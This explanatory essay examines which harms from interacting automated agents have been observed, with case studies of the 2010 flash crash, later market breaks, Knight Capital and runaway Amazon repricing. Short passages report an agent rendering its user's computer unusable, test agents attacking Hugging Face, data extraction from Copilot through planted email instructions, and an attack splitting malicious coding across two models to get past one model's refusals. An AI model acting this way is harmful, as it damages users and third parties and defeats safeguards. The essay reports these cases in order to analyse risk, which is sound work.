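# Which harms from interacting AI systems have actually been observed

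## What counts as an observed multi-agent harm

A multi-agent harm is a loss someone suffers because two or more software agents respond to each other. An agent here is software that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Some agents follow fixed rules, as many stock-trading programs do. Others learn, like a program that works out by trial and error which petrol price earns the most. In a language-model agent, a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) makes the decisions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. Companies are putting more and more agents into the same markets, websites and computer networks, and some AI safety researchers expect groups of agents to do damage that testing each one alone would not reveal.

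People who make this argument tend to cite the same few events. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed for several minutes while trading programs bought and sold at high speed. Two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. Bots on Wikipedia undid each other's edits. In 2026, OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

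As evidence, these events have little in common. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long survey of the subject, report later findings that trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 crash but did not cause it. They put the textbook in a footnote, as an "amusing and fortunately harmless" example. The attack on Hugging Face reached a real company, but it came out of a test and not out of ordinary use. Five questions help to tell such cases apart:

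1. Where did it happen: in the field (that is, in ordinary use), in a test that reached outsiders, in a staged experiment, or only in an argument about what might happen?
2. Who lost what?
3. Would the same harm have happened with one agent alone, or with agents unable to observe each other? This is the interaction test.
4. What kind of software was involved: fixed rules, a learning algorithm or a language model?
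5. How good is the source: an official inquiry, logs that outsiders have seen, a company's statement or an anecdote?

### Losses and near misses

A realised harm is a loss that a real party suffered. In a near miss, something stopped a harm that was under way or that an agent had at least attempted. These terms roughly correspond to the OECD's definitions of AI incidents and hazards, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses as its starting point. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Hazards are a broader category than near misses because they can include weaknesses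 that nobody has tried to exploit.

Two examples from Ezell and colleagues show the difference between a demonstrated danger and an actual loss. In the first, security testers found that they could extract a user's sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by planting instructions in an email. In the second, an agent with remote access to its user's machine altered the system until the computer was unusable. That loss was real, but only one agent took part, so it isn't evidence of multi-agent risk.

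Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents because both help investigators find causes. Near misses involving AI agents also help investigators find causes. They can show that a mechanism of harm works outside the laboratory, but not how much damage would have followed. Counting them as harms overstates how much harm has been observed.

The opposite error is also possible, because some victims never learn they were harmed. Collusion is coordination between agents against the interest of a third party, and it is tacit when the agents exchange no messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, points out that the companies running colluding agents typically gain at consumers' expense. A customer who unknowingly pays a few cents too much won't report it, so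 a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no collusion has taken place.

### The interaction test

Suppose an office has a heater and an air conditioner from different suppliers. The heater's controller is set to keep the room at 22 degrees or above, and the air conditioner's to keep it at 20 or below. Each raises its power by one notch for every ten minutes the room misses its target. On Friday evening the room is at 21 degrees, so both step up. The heating and cooling cancel out, so the room stays at about 21 and both keep stepping up until they reach full power. They run that way until Monday, and the weekend costs the firm €900 instead of the usual €100.

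Without the air conditioner, the heater warms the room to 22 degrees and then reduces its output, and the bill is €100. If both machines run in separate rooms, where neither thermometer registers what the other machine does, the air conditioner soon stops running, the heater behaves normally, and the bill is again about €100. The extra €800 appears only when the machines can respond to each other, so this harm passes the test.

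The two controllers never exchange a message, but they are linked through the air in the office. Reid and colleagues count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can read and write. The controllers form a feedback loop, a cycle in which each system's output becomes the other's input and drives it further. (Engineers also use the term for cycles that stabilize a system.) Many of the famous cases are loops of this kind, but a multi-agent harm need not be one. Two sellers whose programs settle on a high price do harm even though nothing escalates.

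Both halves of the test are necessary, because some harms need many agents but no interaction. Suppose a weather service sends out a false reading of minus 30 degrees, and a thousand heaters in a thousand buildings run at full power all weekend. One heater could not have caused so large a loss, but the bills would have been the same if every heater had been isolated from the others. This is a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a fault, without responding to each other.

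Language models are prone to correlated failures, since thousands of agents may run on copies of one model. Different models also often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Hammond and colleagues include correlated failures among multi-agent risks, which is reasonable for someone deciding what to worry about. They are still worth separating from harmful interactions because the remedies differ. A shared fault calls for a repair or more variety among the models, whereas a harmful interaction calls for a change in how the agents connect. Such an interaction may persist even if every agent works as designed.

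Harms in markets are hard to classify. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which many agents respond to the same signal at once and produce a surge, which they compare to a flash crash. If every program sells because of the same news, and would have sold whatever the others did, the programs share a cause but aren't interacting. If the first sales push the price down and the lower price triggers more sales, they are interacting. The price chart looks much the same in both cases, so only detailed records of who traded when, and on what information, can distinguish them. A real crash may involve both.

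Harm from one person directing many tools can also resemble multi-agent harm. A caretaker with a grudge could set the heater and the air conditioner to full power by hand and run up the same €900 bill, but the caretaker would be doing the coordinating. A less clear example comes from 2024 experiments by Jones and colleagues, described by Hammond and colleagues, in which an attacker split a malicious task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that doesn't. The pair succeeded in producing code with deliberate security holes 43% of the time, while single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. The attack mostly fails without both models, so it meets half of the test, but a person planned how to combine them. The case for calling such a harm multi-agent gets stronger as the agents do more of the planning and act more on each other's results without instruction.

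Investigators cannot rerun a real event with one agent removed, so they have to rely on time-stamped logs, comparisons with places where only one party used the software, or attempts to reproduce the event. They will often conclude that one agent alone would have done some of the damage and that the interaction made it worse.

### Place, software and source

A harm in the field shows that such harm occurs when people use the software ordinarily, while an experiment shows that it can occur under conditions a researcher chose, often to produce it. Tests that harm people outside the experiment fall between the two. The victims are real, but the testers may have removed safeguards or set goals that no customer would set, so the frequency of these accidents is weak evidence of how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

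The kind of software matters because evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to another. Reid and colleagues, for instance, support their account of collusion with a study of petrol stations in Germany and with simulations of language models. The petrol study covers prices that drivers actually paid, but the pricing software did not use language models, and no customers paid anything in the simulations. Together, the two could be mistaken for evidence that language models have colluded at customers' expense, which neither shows.

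Few harms from language-model agents have been confirmed in real-world use either, partly because these agents have had few opportunities to interact. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools that send out helper agents. In customer service, one agent would typically hand a query to another and stop, which left little room for interaction.

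Ezell and colleagues explain why public databases of AI incidents rarely establish what caused an event. Reporting is voluntary and draws mostly on public information, which leaves out the agent's activity logs and written reasoning. To establish causes, they argue, an investigator needs those logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Even the developer may be unsure of the cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

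The difficulty grows with several agents, because the interaction test requires records from both sides and each company can usually see only its own agent's. Even a fully accurate statement from one company may therefore not be enough to apply the test.

### A taxonomy of multi-agent risks

The most useful vocabulary for how groups of agents fail comes from a survey by Hammond and colleagues, published in February 2025 by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity. The survey excludes any risk that a single AI system could pose in essentially the same way. This rule is close to the interaction test, but it applies to kinds of risk rather than particular events.

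They distinguish three failure modes. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. In one of their experiments, two language models had to make way for emergency vehicles. The researchers had trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals end up with a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. Wars and overfishing both fit this definition. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between sellers who ought to compete.

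Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures (training or competition that favours bad behaviour), destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has but no individual member has), and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate their survey with a mix of historical events, experiments and invented scenarios. The invented scenarios include an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, and a group of moderation bots that gradually shifts the politics of a social network. Of the survey's thirteen formal case studies, seven retell other researchers' published results, three are new experiments, and three are historical. Emergent agency has no case study, and the survey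 describes discussion of it as "quite speculative". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the survey, also says that most of the dynamics it lists "have not yet emerged".

The survey labels each case study by type, but someone citing an example can easily leave out the label. An event labelled "historical" also doesn't necessarily pass the interaction test. Two of the three historical studies cover the 2010 crash and the German petrol stations. The third covers automated weapons. It describes Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated, and an American missile defence system that shot down a British aircraft in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it instead. Hammond and colleagues aptly use the case to show the danger of commitments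 that a machine carries out automatically. But the two deaths involved one automated system and the people supervising it, with no second agent for the system to respond to.

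## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and later market breaks

The flash crash is among the best-documented events that people cite as multi-agent harm. The Chicago exchange where the crash began recorded every trade and the account behind it, and US regulators had access to those records. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall came from trading programs responding to each other.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and each E-mini contract was worth a little over $50,000 at the time. High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold each position briefly.

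### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, published a joint staff report on the flash crash about five months after it happened. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces much of the report's summary.

By 2:30 p.m. in New York, worries about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow Jones index of leading US shares down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

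At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The staff report does not name the company, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. The company had earlier sold at least as many contracts by combining manual orders with programs that also took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 took more than five hours.

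High-frequency traders probably bought the first batches. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell by roughly 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between the prices of nearly identical assets, bought the cheap futures while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the fall from the Chicago futures market to the New York share market.

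The steepest part of the fall began at 2:45:13. Over the next 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half the market's total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were buying contracts and reselling them to each other, which the staff report calls a "hot-potato" effect. Offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

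At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. This safeguard activates when a chain of orders is about to push the price too far at once. Traders can enter or withdraw orders during the pause, but no trades go through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

A second crisis then followed in individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to pause after a large price move. While staff checked for faulty data or news they had missed, the offers to buy some shares disappeared. Orders to sell at any price then traded against "stub quotes", placeholder offers as low as a cent that market makers posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture had been trading at around $40. An incident paper by CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, records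 a trade in them at one cent at 2:47:54, when E-mini prices were already rising again. A few other shares traded at up to $100,000.

Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. All were at prices at least 60% away from the security's price at 2:40.

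### How selling tied to volume speeds up

Under the program's rule, trading among other firms could accelerate its sales. After a minute in which 10,000 E-mini contracts change hands, the program sells 900. Suppose high-frequency traders buy those 900 and pass them around until the next minute's total reaches 30,000. The program then sells 2,700, three times as many, even though no new buyer wants to keep the contracts for longer than a few seconds. The traders now have more contracts to pass around.

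According to the staff report, the program sold faster as volume rose, although buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. In the talk *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle (2014), one of the economists who analysed the trading records, also links the hot-potato trading to the pace of the sale.

A loop like this does not always escalate. The program sells 9 contracts for every 100 traded, so each contract it sells must lead to about 11 contracts of trading for the next minute's sales to match the last minute's. If it leads to fewer, the loop dies away. Contracts can change hands that often when computers are trading them, but much of that afternoon's volume would have occurred without the program, so it is hard to isolate what the loop added.

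The actual figures are close to the example. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or some 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 between the pause and about 2:51, or around 7,000 a minute, and prices rose the whole time. Its rule did much more damage during the slower selling, when few other traders wanted to buy, than during the recovery, when buyers had returned.

### What the high-frequency traders did

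The most detailed study of the traders' behaviour is *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. They used the CFTC's confidential data to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they had traded over the three days before the crash. Sixteen accounts counted as high-frequency traders, and on 6 May these did more than a quarter of all E-mini trading.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in these firms' holdings with changes in the price, first on the three ordinary days and then while the market was falling. The relationship stayed essentially the same for the high-frequency traders but changed for slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day, though much less often.

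A trading habit that is harmless in a normal market can do damage in a thin one. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Together they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts. When their holdings approached the usual limit, they sold as they always did, but this time hardly anyone else was buying.

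They were also quick to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moved. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for about 34% of the purchases in which a buyer accepted a seller's standing offer. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before a price rise and 15% immediately after it. The pattern was much the same for price falls, and it persisted on 6 May.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The more cautious published version says only that their trading pattern did not change. It draws no causal conclusions from the link between holdings and prices, because each affects the other.

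### Objections to the official account

CME Group (2010) disputed the staff report on the day it came out, saying that the fund company's sale was a legitimate hedge, that it made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that more than half of it went through while prices were rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund company accounted for less than 5% of all sales.

CME had an interest in defending its market, but nobody seems to have contested these numbers. Still, they are weaker evidence in the program's favor than they appear. The program based its sales on 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of trading would fall below 9% when trading accelerated. In the example above, the program sells 900 contracts, which is only 3% of the 30,000 traded.

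Total sales also include every contract that a high-frequency trader bought and sold again a second later. The selling that pushes a price down comes from people who don't plan to buy back. Between 2:32 and 2:45, according to the staff report, investors who were reducing their holdings sold a little over 80,000 contracts net, while those building up holdings bought about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, and if everyone else had traded the same way, the sellers would have sold about 45,000, fewer than the buyers bought. Others would surely have traded differently, but the calculation still suggests that the sale mattered far more than 5% implies.

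Another explanation is that the links between markets broke. Normally, a seller in Chicago can reach buyers in New York through arbitrageurs, who buy in one place and sell in the other. *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, argues that this link broke before prices collapsed, leaving each seller with only the buyers in their own market. Their evidence is that prices for the same asset drifted apart on different exchanges. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports such gaps seconds before the fall, both in the index products and in the 31 shares that crashed hardest. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen adds that the shares whose links failed first were also the first to crash.

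The two researchers call their evidence "suggestive". If they are right, part of the harm came from programs that stopped responding to each other across markets. It is unclear why they stopped. Yueshen mentions that even a cable fault could cut such a link. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible reason for traders to withdraw. Reports of SPY trades reached the public feed later and later as the crash went on, until they were 90 seconds behind. They could not tell whether the delay made traders withdraw or was a side effect of heavy trading. The SEC and CFTC staff did not think data delays were the main cause.

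### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that others see supply or demand that isn't there. According to the CFTC (2015), Sarao had modified ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders at once and keep moving them, so that they were visible but stayed at least three or four price steps from where they might trade.

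Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) summarises the parallel civil case, in which Sarao agreed to pay more than $38 million in penalties and repayments. The court found that on 6 May the program changed its orders over 81,000 times, that these orders made up 20–29% of all standing offers to sell, and that they contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that Sarao was sentenced to a year of home detention after helping the government find other cheats.

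This does not establish that Sarao caused the crash. The orders disappeared at 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall, so any effect must have come from discouraging buyers beforehand. The CFTC alleged that Sarao used the program on more than 400 trading days in five years, and the market did not collapse on the others. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full record of orders and found that large imbalances so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing could have caused the crash and thought the staff report's explanation fitted the data, but they could not rule out that another firm's program was monitoring these imbalances.

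If Sarao fooled a program, his case would involve interaction between agents, though a person had designed one agent to fool the others.

### Would one program have been enough?

The crash only partly passes the interaction test, because a single program, started by a person who chose its settings, supplied most of the extra selling. In economic models that Kirilenko and colleagues cite, a large enough sale can crash a market without any software if the usual buyers are willing to take only limited risk. Prices would therefore probably have fallen somewhat whatever the other programs did.

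The interaction plausibly affected how fast and how far prices fell. The program responded to volume that other programs were generating, high-frequency traders responded to each other's sales, and share-trading systems shut down because of price moves that the first two had helped to cause. Staff at trading firms also played a part by deciding whether to restart the systems, and some went back to trading by hand. Researchers cannot determine exactly how much each of these causes contributed because, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, they cannot see the instructions inside the trading programs.

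### Paper losses and lasting losses

US shares had lost roughly a trillion dollars in value at the lowest point of the crash, a figure reports often mention, but they regained nearly all of it within half an hour. The Dow fell almost 1,000 points and closed 348 points down, and some of that decline came before the crash. An investor who owned an ordinary spread of shares and did not trade between 2:30 and 3:30 p.m. lost little or nothing to the crash itself.

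The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom. Many were small investors with stop-loss orders, which are instructions to a broker to sell automatically if a share drops below a chosen price. The exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price. Someone whose $40 share sold for $20 therefore could not undo the sale, even if the share was back at $40 ten minutes later.

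In September 2010 the SEC's head, Mary Schapiro, said that the crash had set off about $2 billion of such orders. According to the brokerage Themis Trading's notes on the speech, that would mean about $200 million in losses if the orders sold on average at 10% below the day's closing price. Listeners told the US radio programme Marketplace (2011) that some investors also owed large tax bills because the forced sales counted as taking a profit.

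The fund company that started the selling may have been the largest single loser. Yueshen estimates that it lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. It sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the low point, when E-minis were recovering more slowly than SPY, so it was selling at a discount to practically the same asset in New York. Schapiro later called 6 May a "very profitable day" for high-frequency traders, according to *SEC Chairman*, a note by the US fund industry's association, ICI.

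These harms actually occurred, and they probably total a few hundred million dollars. Part of each loss was a gain for whoever bought the underpriced shares.

### US government bonds, 15 October 2014

On the morning of 15 October 2014, prices in the US government bond market, one of the largest and most heavily traded in the world, rose sharply and fell back within about twelve minutes. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no news during those twelve minutes could explain a move of that size.

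Five US agencies investigated the swing in Treasury prices on 15 October 2014. The U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015) found no "clear, single cause", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer (2015), even though it drew on trading records that are not public. InvestmentNews' *Banks and speed traders faulted for huge Oct. 15 Treasury price swing* (2015) reports that banks had offered to buy few bonds or none for part of the time, and that high-frequency firms had contributed to the swings. Why so much trading continued while prices moved so violently remained "an open question", according to a law-firm summary on JD Supra.

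Jaswal (2015), in *Fixed income markets and 'self-trading'*, notes that the same firm was on both sides of 14.9% of trading in ten-year bonds and 11.5% of trading in the matching futures. Most of these were trading firms whose separate automated systems had traded with each other. This is direct evidence of programs interacting by accident, at a scale large enough to inflate the volume that other programs were monitoring. The agencies did not show that this self-trading moved the price.

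### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar and regained much of it within minutes. A committee of central banks at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) concluded in January 2017 that several factors had combined. Few people trade sterling at that hour, and the traders on duty in Asia had less experience with it. Banks that had sold options, a kind of insurance against currency moves, had to sell more pounds as the pound fell in order to protect themselves. Stop-loss orders added to the selling.

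Hedging of this kind forms a feedback loop whether a person or a program does it, and the committee could not determine how much of the fall algorithms caused. It did find that a safety measure, the Chicago exchange's pause in sterling futures trading, may have made things worse, because some firms whose programs relied on futures prices stopped quoting in the main currency market. A pause at the same exchange in 2010 had helped prices recover. The effects differed because E-mini futures trade only on that exchange, while most currency trading takes place elsewhere and continued during the pause.

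### Crypto, 10 October 2025

The clearest of the three loops occurred in cryptocurrency. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices dropped sharply within hours. Many traders had bought with borrowed money. Someone who puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of bitcoin has nothing left after a 10% fall, so the exchange's software sells the bitcoin before the price falls that far. This forced sale, called a liquidation, pushes the price down, which brings other borrowers to their limits and causes more liquidations.

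The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions liquidated in a day, belonging to about 1.6 million traders. That figure is the full size of the positions, including the borrowed part, though people often repeat it as the amount lost. The traders' own stakes were much smaller, and a later recovery in prices did not restore them.

The token USDe is supposed to be worth a dollar, but it fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while staying much closer to a dollar almost everywhere else. Binance had been valuing customers' collateral at the price on its own platform, so some customers lost positions because of the drop there. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation.

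Exchanges publish their liquidation rules, so it is clear that software did the forced selling and that one sale could cause the next. It is uncertain how much prices would have fallen on the tariff news alone. Most of the evidence comes from exchanges, which had reasons to blame the news or each other, and from firms that collect the exchanges' data. This evidence is weaker than the account-level records that US agencies used for 2010 and 2014.

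### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Other firms' programs did not contribute to the loss. The SEC described what happened in an October 2013 order.

Knight had been installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function, unused for years, and the new software used the same on-off signal that had once switched the old function on. When customers' orders arrived on the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth began sending orders to the market over and over because Knight had earlier moved the code that notified the old function when an order was complete.

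The faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers malfunction too.

Other traders' programs were on the opposite side of many of these trades, and some surely profited, but they were not necessary for the harm. The server would have kept buying high and selling low against human traders, because its instructions did not depend on how anyone responded. Knight's loss was larger than any single loss that researchers have documented from the flash crash, and it lasted. The firm needed a rescue within days and agreed to a takeover before the end of the year. Better testing of Knight's software could have prevented the loss,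 whereas
 better testing of the fund company's selling program in 2010 would have shown that it did what its designers intended.

### Has AI trading caused a crash yet?

The programs in all these events followed fixed rules or, where investigators could not inspect them, showed no sign of doing anything more sophisticated. Investigators did not identify a language model as a cause of any of the events, and the first four happened before ChatGPT existed.

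Central banks have treated a crash caused by newer AI as a future possibility. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, published *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. The committee warned that firms relying on similar models could make the same trades and all sell at once in a crisis. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The committee presented both as risks to monitor and cited no case of either happening.

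Cases may be lacking partly because financial firms have given AI little freedom so far. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of the AI uses that firms reported made decisions with full autonomy. The survey is now two years old and covered all kinds of financial work, from fraud checks to customer service.

Another possible reason is that regulators might not recognise a case when one occurs. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked comparable data on it. Trading records show which account placed an order, but usually not what kind of model generated it. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority for waiting to see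 what happened, and urged them to test how firms would cope with a market shock driven by AI. The inquiry into the 2014 bond market had trading records from five agencies and still could not settle on a cause, so a regulator without data on the models involved would have even less chance of attributing a crash to AI.

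## Runaway repricing on Amazon

Many Amazon sellers use repricing software, which changes their prices automatically when competitors change theirs. In April 2011 two such programs pushed the price of a biology textbook to nearly $24 million. Because Amazon's prices are public, an outsider could work out both programs' rules from the product page. Nobody could do that for the trading programs of 2010. Another repricing failure, in December 2014, did far more harm than the textbook loop by cutting many UK sellers' prices to a penny. The evidence points to a fault in one company's software, though some accounts describe it as a second feedback loop.

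### The $23,698,655.93 textbook

Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, recorded the first case in a blog post, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A researcher in Eisen's lab wanted another copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon had 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones. The cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91 and the other about $2.2 million.

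The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and by evening the more expensive one had reached $3,536,675.57. Eisen kept reloading the page and found that once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. On 18 April bordeebook's copy peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping.

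The two pricing rules almost fully explain the peak price. Applying them for eight more rounds from $3,536,675.57 gives a figure within $50 of the peak, and rounding in the published multipliers can explain the difference. The used copies at $35 apparently had no effect on the prices either program set.

Profnath presumably had a copy and used this rule to slightly undercut the other sellers of new copies, like a shop that charges $9.98 when its neighbour charges $10.

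Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy and send it on if someone ordered. A seller who always charges more than the competition should rarely sell anything, but bordeebook had far more good customer ratings than most sellers, and some buyers will pay extra for a seller they trust. If profnath asked $100, bordeebook would list the book at $127.06 and keep about $27 from a sale, minus postage and fees. Its price would have to follow profnath's, or it might have to buy the book for more than its customer paid.

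Another possible explanation comes from the rare-book dealer Dan Gregory (2011), who writes in *The Genetics of Book Price Design* that some sellers deliberately overprice so that buyers think their copy is special. Neither bookseller replied to CNN's questions, so bordeebook's reason is unknown.

Each seller's pricing rule works well against a competitor who sets prices independently. Profnath's program used bordeebook's price as a guide to what the book was worth, but bordeebook set that price by adding 27% to profnath's price from the day before.

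### When prices run away

Suppose profnath starts at $100 and bordeebook at $127.06. Profnath moves up to 0.9983 × $127.06, or $126.84, and bordeebook responds with $161.16. Each full cycle multiplies both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

so after *n* cycles a price is 1.2684ⁿ times what it was at the start. A $100 book passes $1,000 after 10 cycles, $1 million after 39 and $23 million after 52. Nobody recorded the real starting price. If it was about $100 and the programs completed one cycle a day, the loop had been running for around six weeks when Eisen's lab came across it.

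When two sellers each set their price at a fixed multiple of the other's, prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is greater than one, and fall towards zero if it is less than one. Profnath undercut Bordeebook by so little that any Bordeebook markup above about 0.17% would have made prices rise, though a markup smaller than the actual 27% would have raised them more slowly.

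A price ceiling in either seller's program would have stopped the climb. If profnath's program had had a $200 limit, bordeebook's price would have stopped at $254.12. Victor Rosenman, the head of the repricing company Feedvisor, called the lack of a limit "a very basic mistake" in CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011).

### How the loop ended

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Eisen assumed that somebody had noticed, and told UPI (2011) that it was probably an Amazon employee. That person may have needed to correct only profnath's price, since bordeebook's rule would then have produced exactly $134.97.

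Correcting the price did not remove the rules, so the climb could have started again, but it probably didn't. By 23 April profnath's copy seemed to have gone and bordeebook was asking $977, according to the blog post *Amazon's $24m book* (2011), on The Daily Parker. Two days later CNN found the book at $976.98 and reported that Eisen thought the price was escalating again, but the technology site AskWoody found the same price on 26 April, when bordeebook had the only new copy. The old loop, at one cycle a day, would have raised bordeebook's price to only about $350 by 23 April, so something else must have produced the $977.

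The price rose by 27% a day with two sellers and stayed the same for about three days with one, so the runaway pricing passes the interaction test.

The runaway repricing caused no known loss. There is no record of a sale near the peak price, and according to Now I Know's *The Making of a Million-Dollar Fly*, there is no reason to think anyone bought a copy. At worst, someone who wanted a new copy had to settle for a used one, and the two sellers missed a sale. The case is good evidence that simple programs can drive each other to absurd results in ordinary use, but it isn't evidence of actual harm.

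### Other absurd prices

Eisen thought it unlikely that the lab had happened to find the only loop of this kind. A reader of the post pointed to another book listed at $900 million, according to the blog The Late Age of Print. Now I Know mentions a shopper who tried to buy a CD-ROM listed at $2.9 billion and whose order Amazon cancelled.

A strange price alone does not show that programs were interacting. In 2018, The New Daily's *Amazon’s curious case of the $2600 used paperback* described second-hand copies of an out-of-print memoir priced between $1,900 and $2,464. Amazon said that some other prices the newspaper had asked about were errors. A seller may also mistype a price or, as Gregory describes, set it high on purpose. Eisen could identify a loop because the two prices kept moving in fixed proportions for days.

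Loops that push prices down are probably more common. Gregory writes that most automated book prices fall as sellers undercut each other, often to a penny, and that high-volume sellers then make their money on the postage. These programs are interacting, but the result is hard to call a harm when buyers get cheap books and many of the sellers planned for the low prices.

People can also exploit repricing programs. One reader of the trade site ChannelX (2014) had heard a seller on the radio describe cutting prices by hand so that competitors' software would follow, waiting for the competitors to sell out at a thin margin, and then raising prices again.

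### The penny sale of December 2014

RepricerExpress, a company in Northern Ireland, provided software that set prices for businesses selling through Amazon. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday 12 December 2014, in the busiest shopping weeks of the year, the software cut many of their prices to as little as 1p. Shoppers bought some sellers' entire stock in under two hours, because the low prices remained after the software was fixed.

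Amazon cancelled most of the orders. The worst-affected sellers were those who paid Amazon to store, pack and ship their goods. A seller who packs its own orders can spot a games console sold for a penny before shipping it, but Amazon's warehouses sent out some orders before the sellers could stop them. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* reports that these sellers could expect to lose the goods and pay Amazon's shipping fee.

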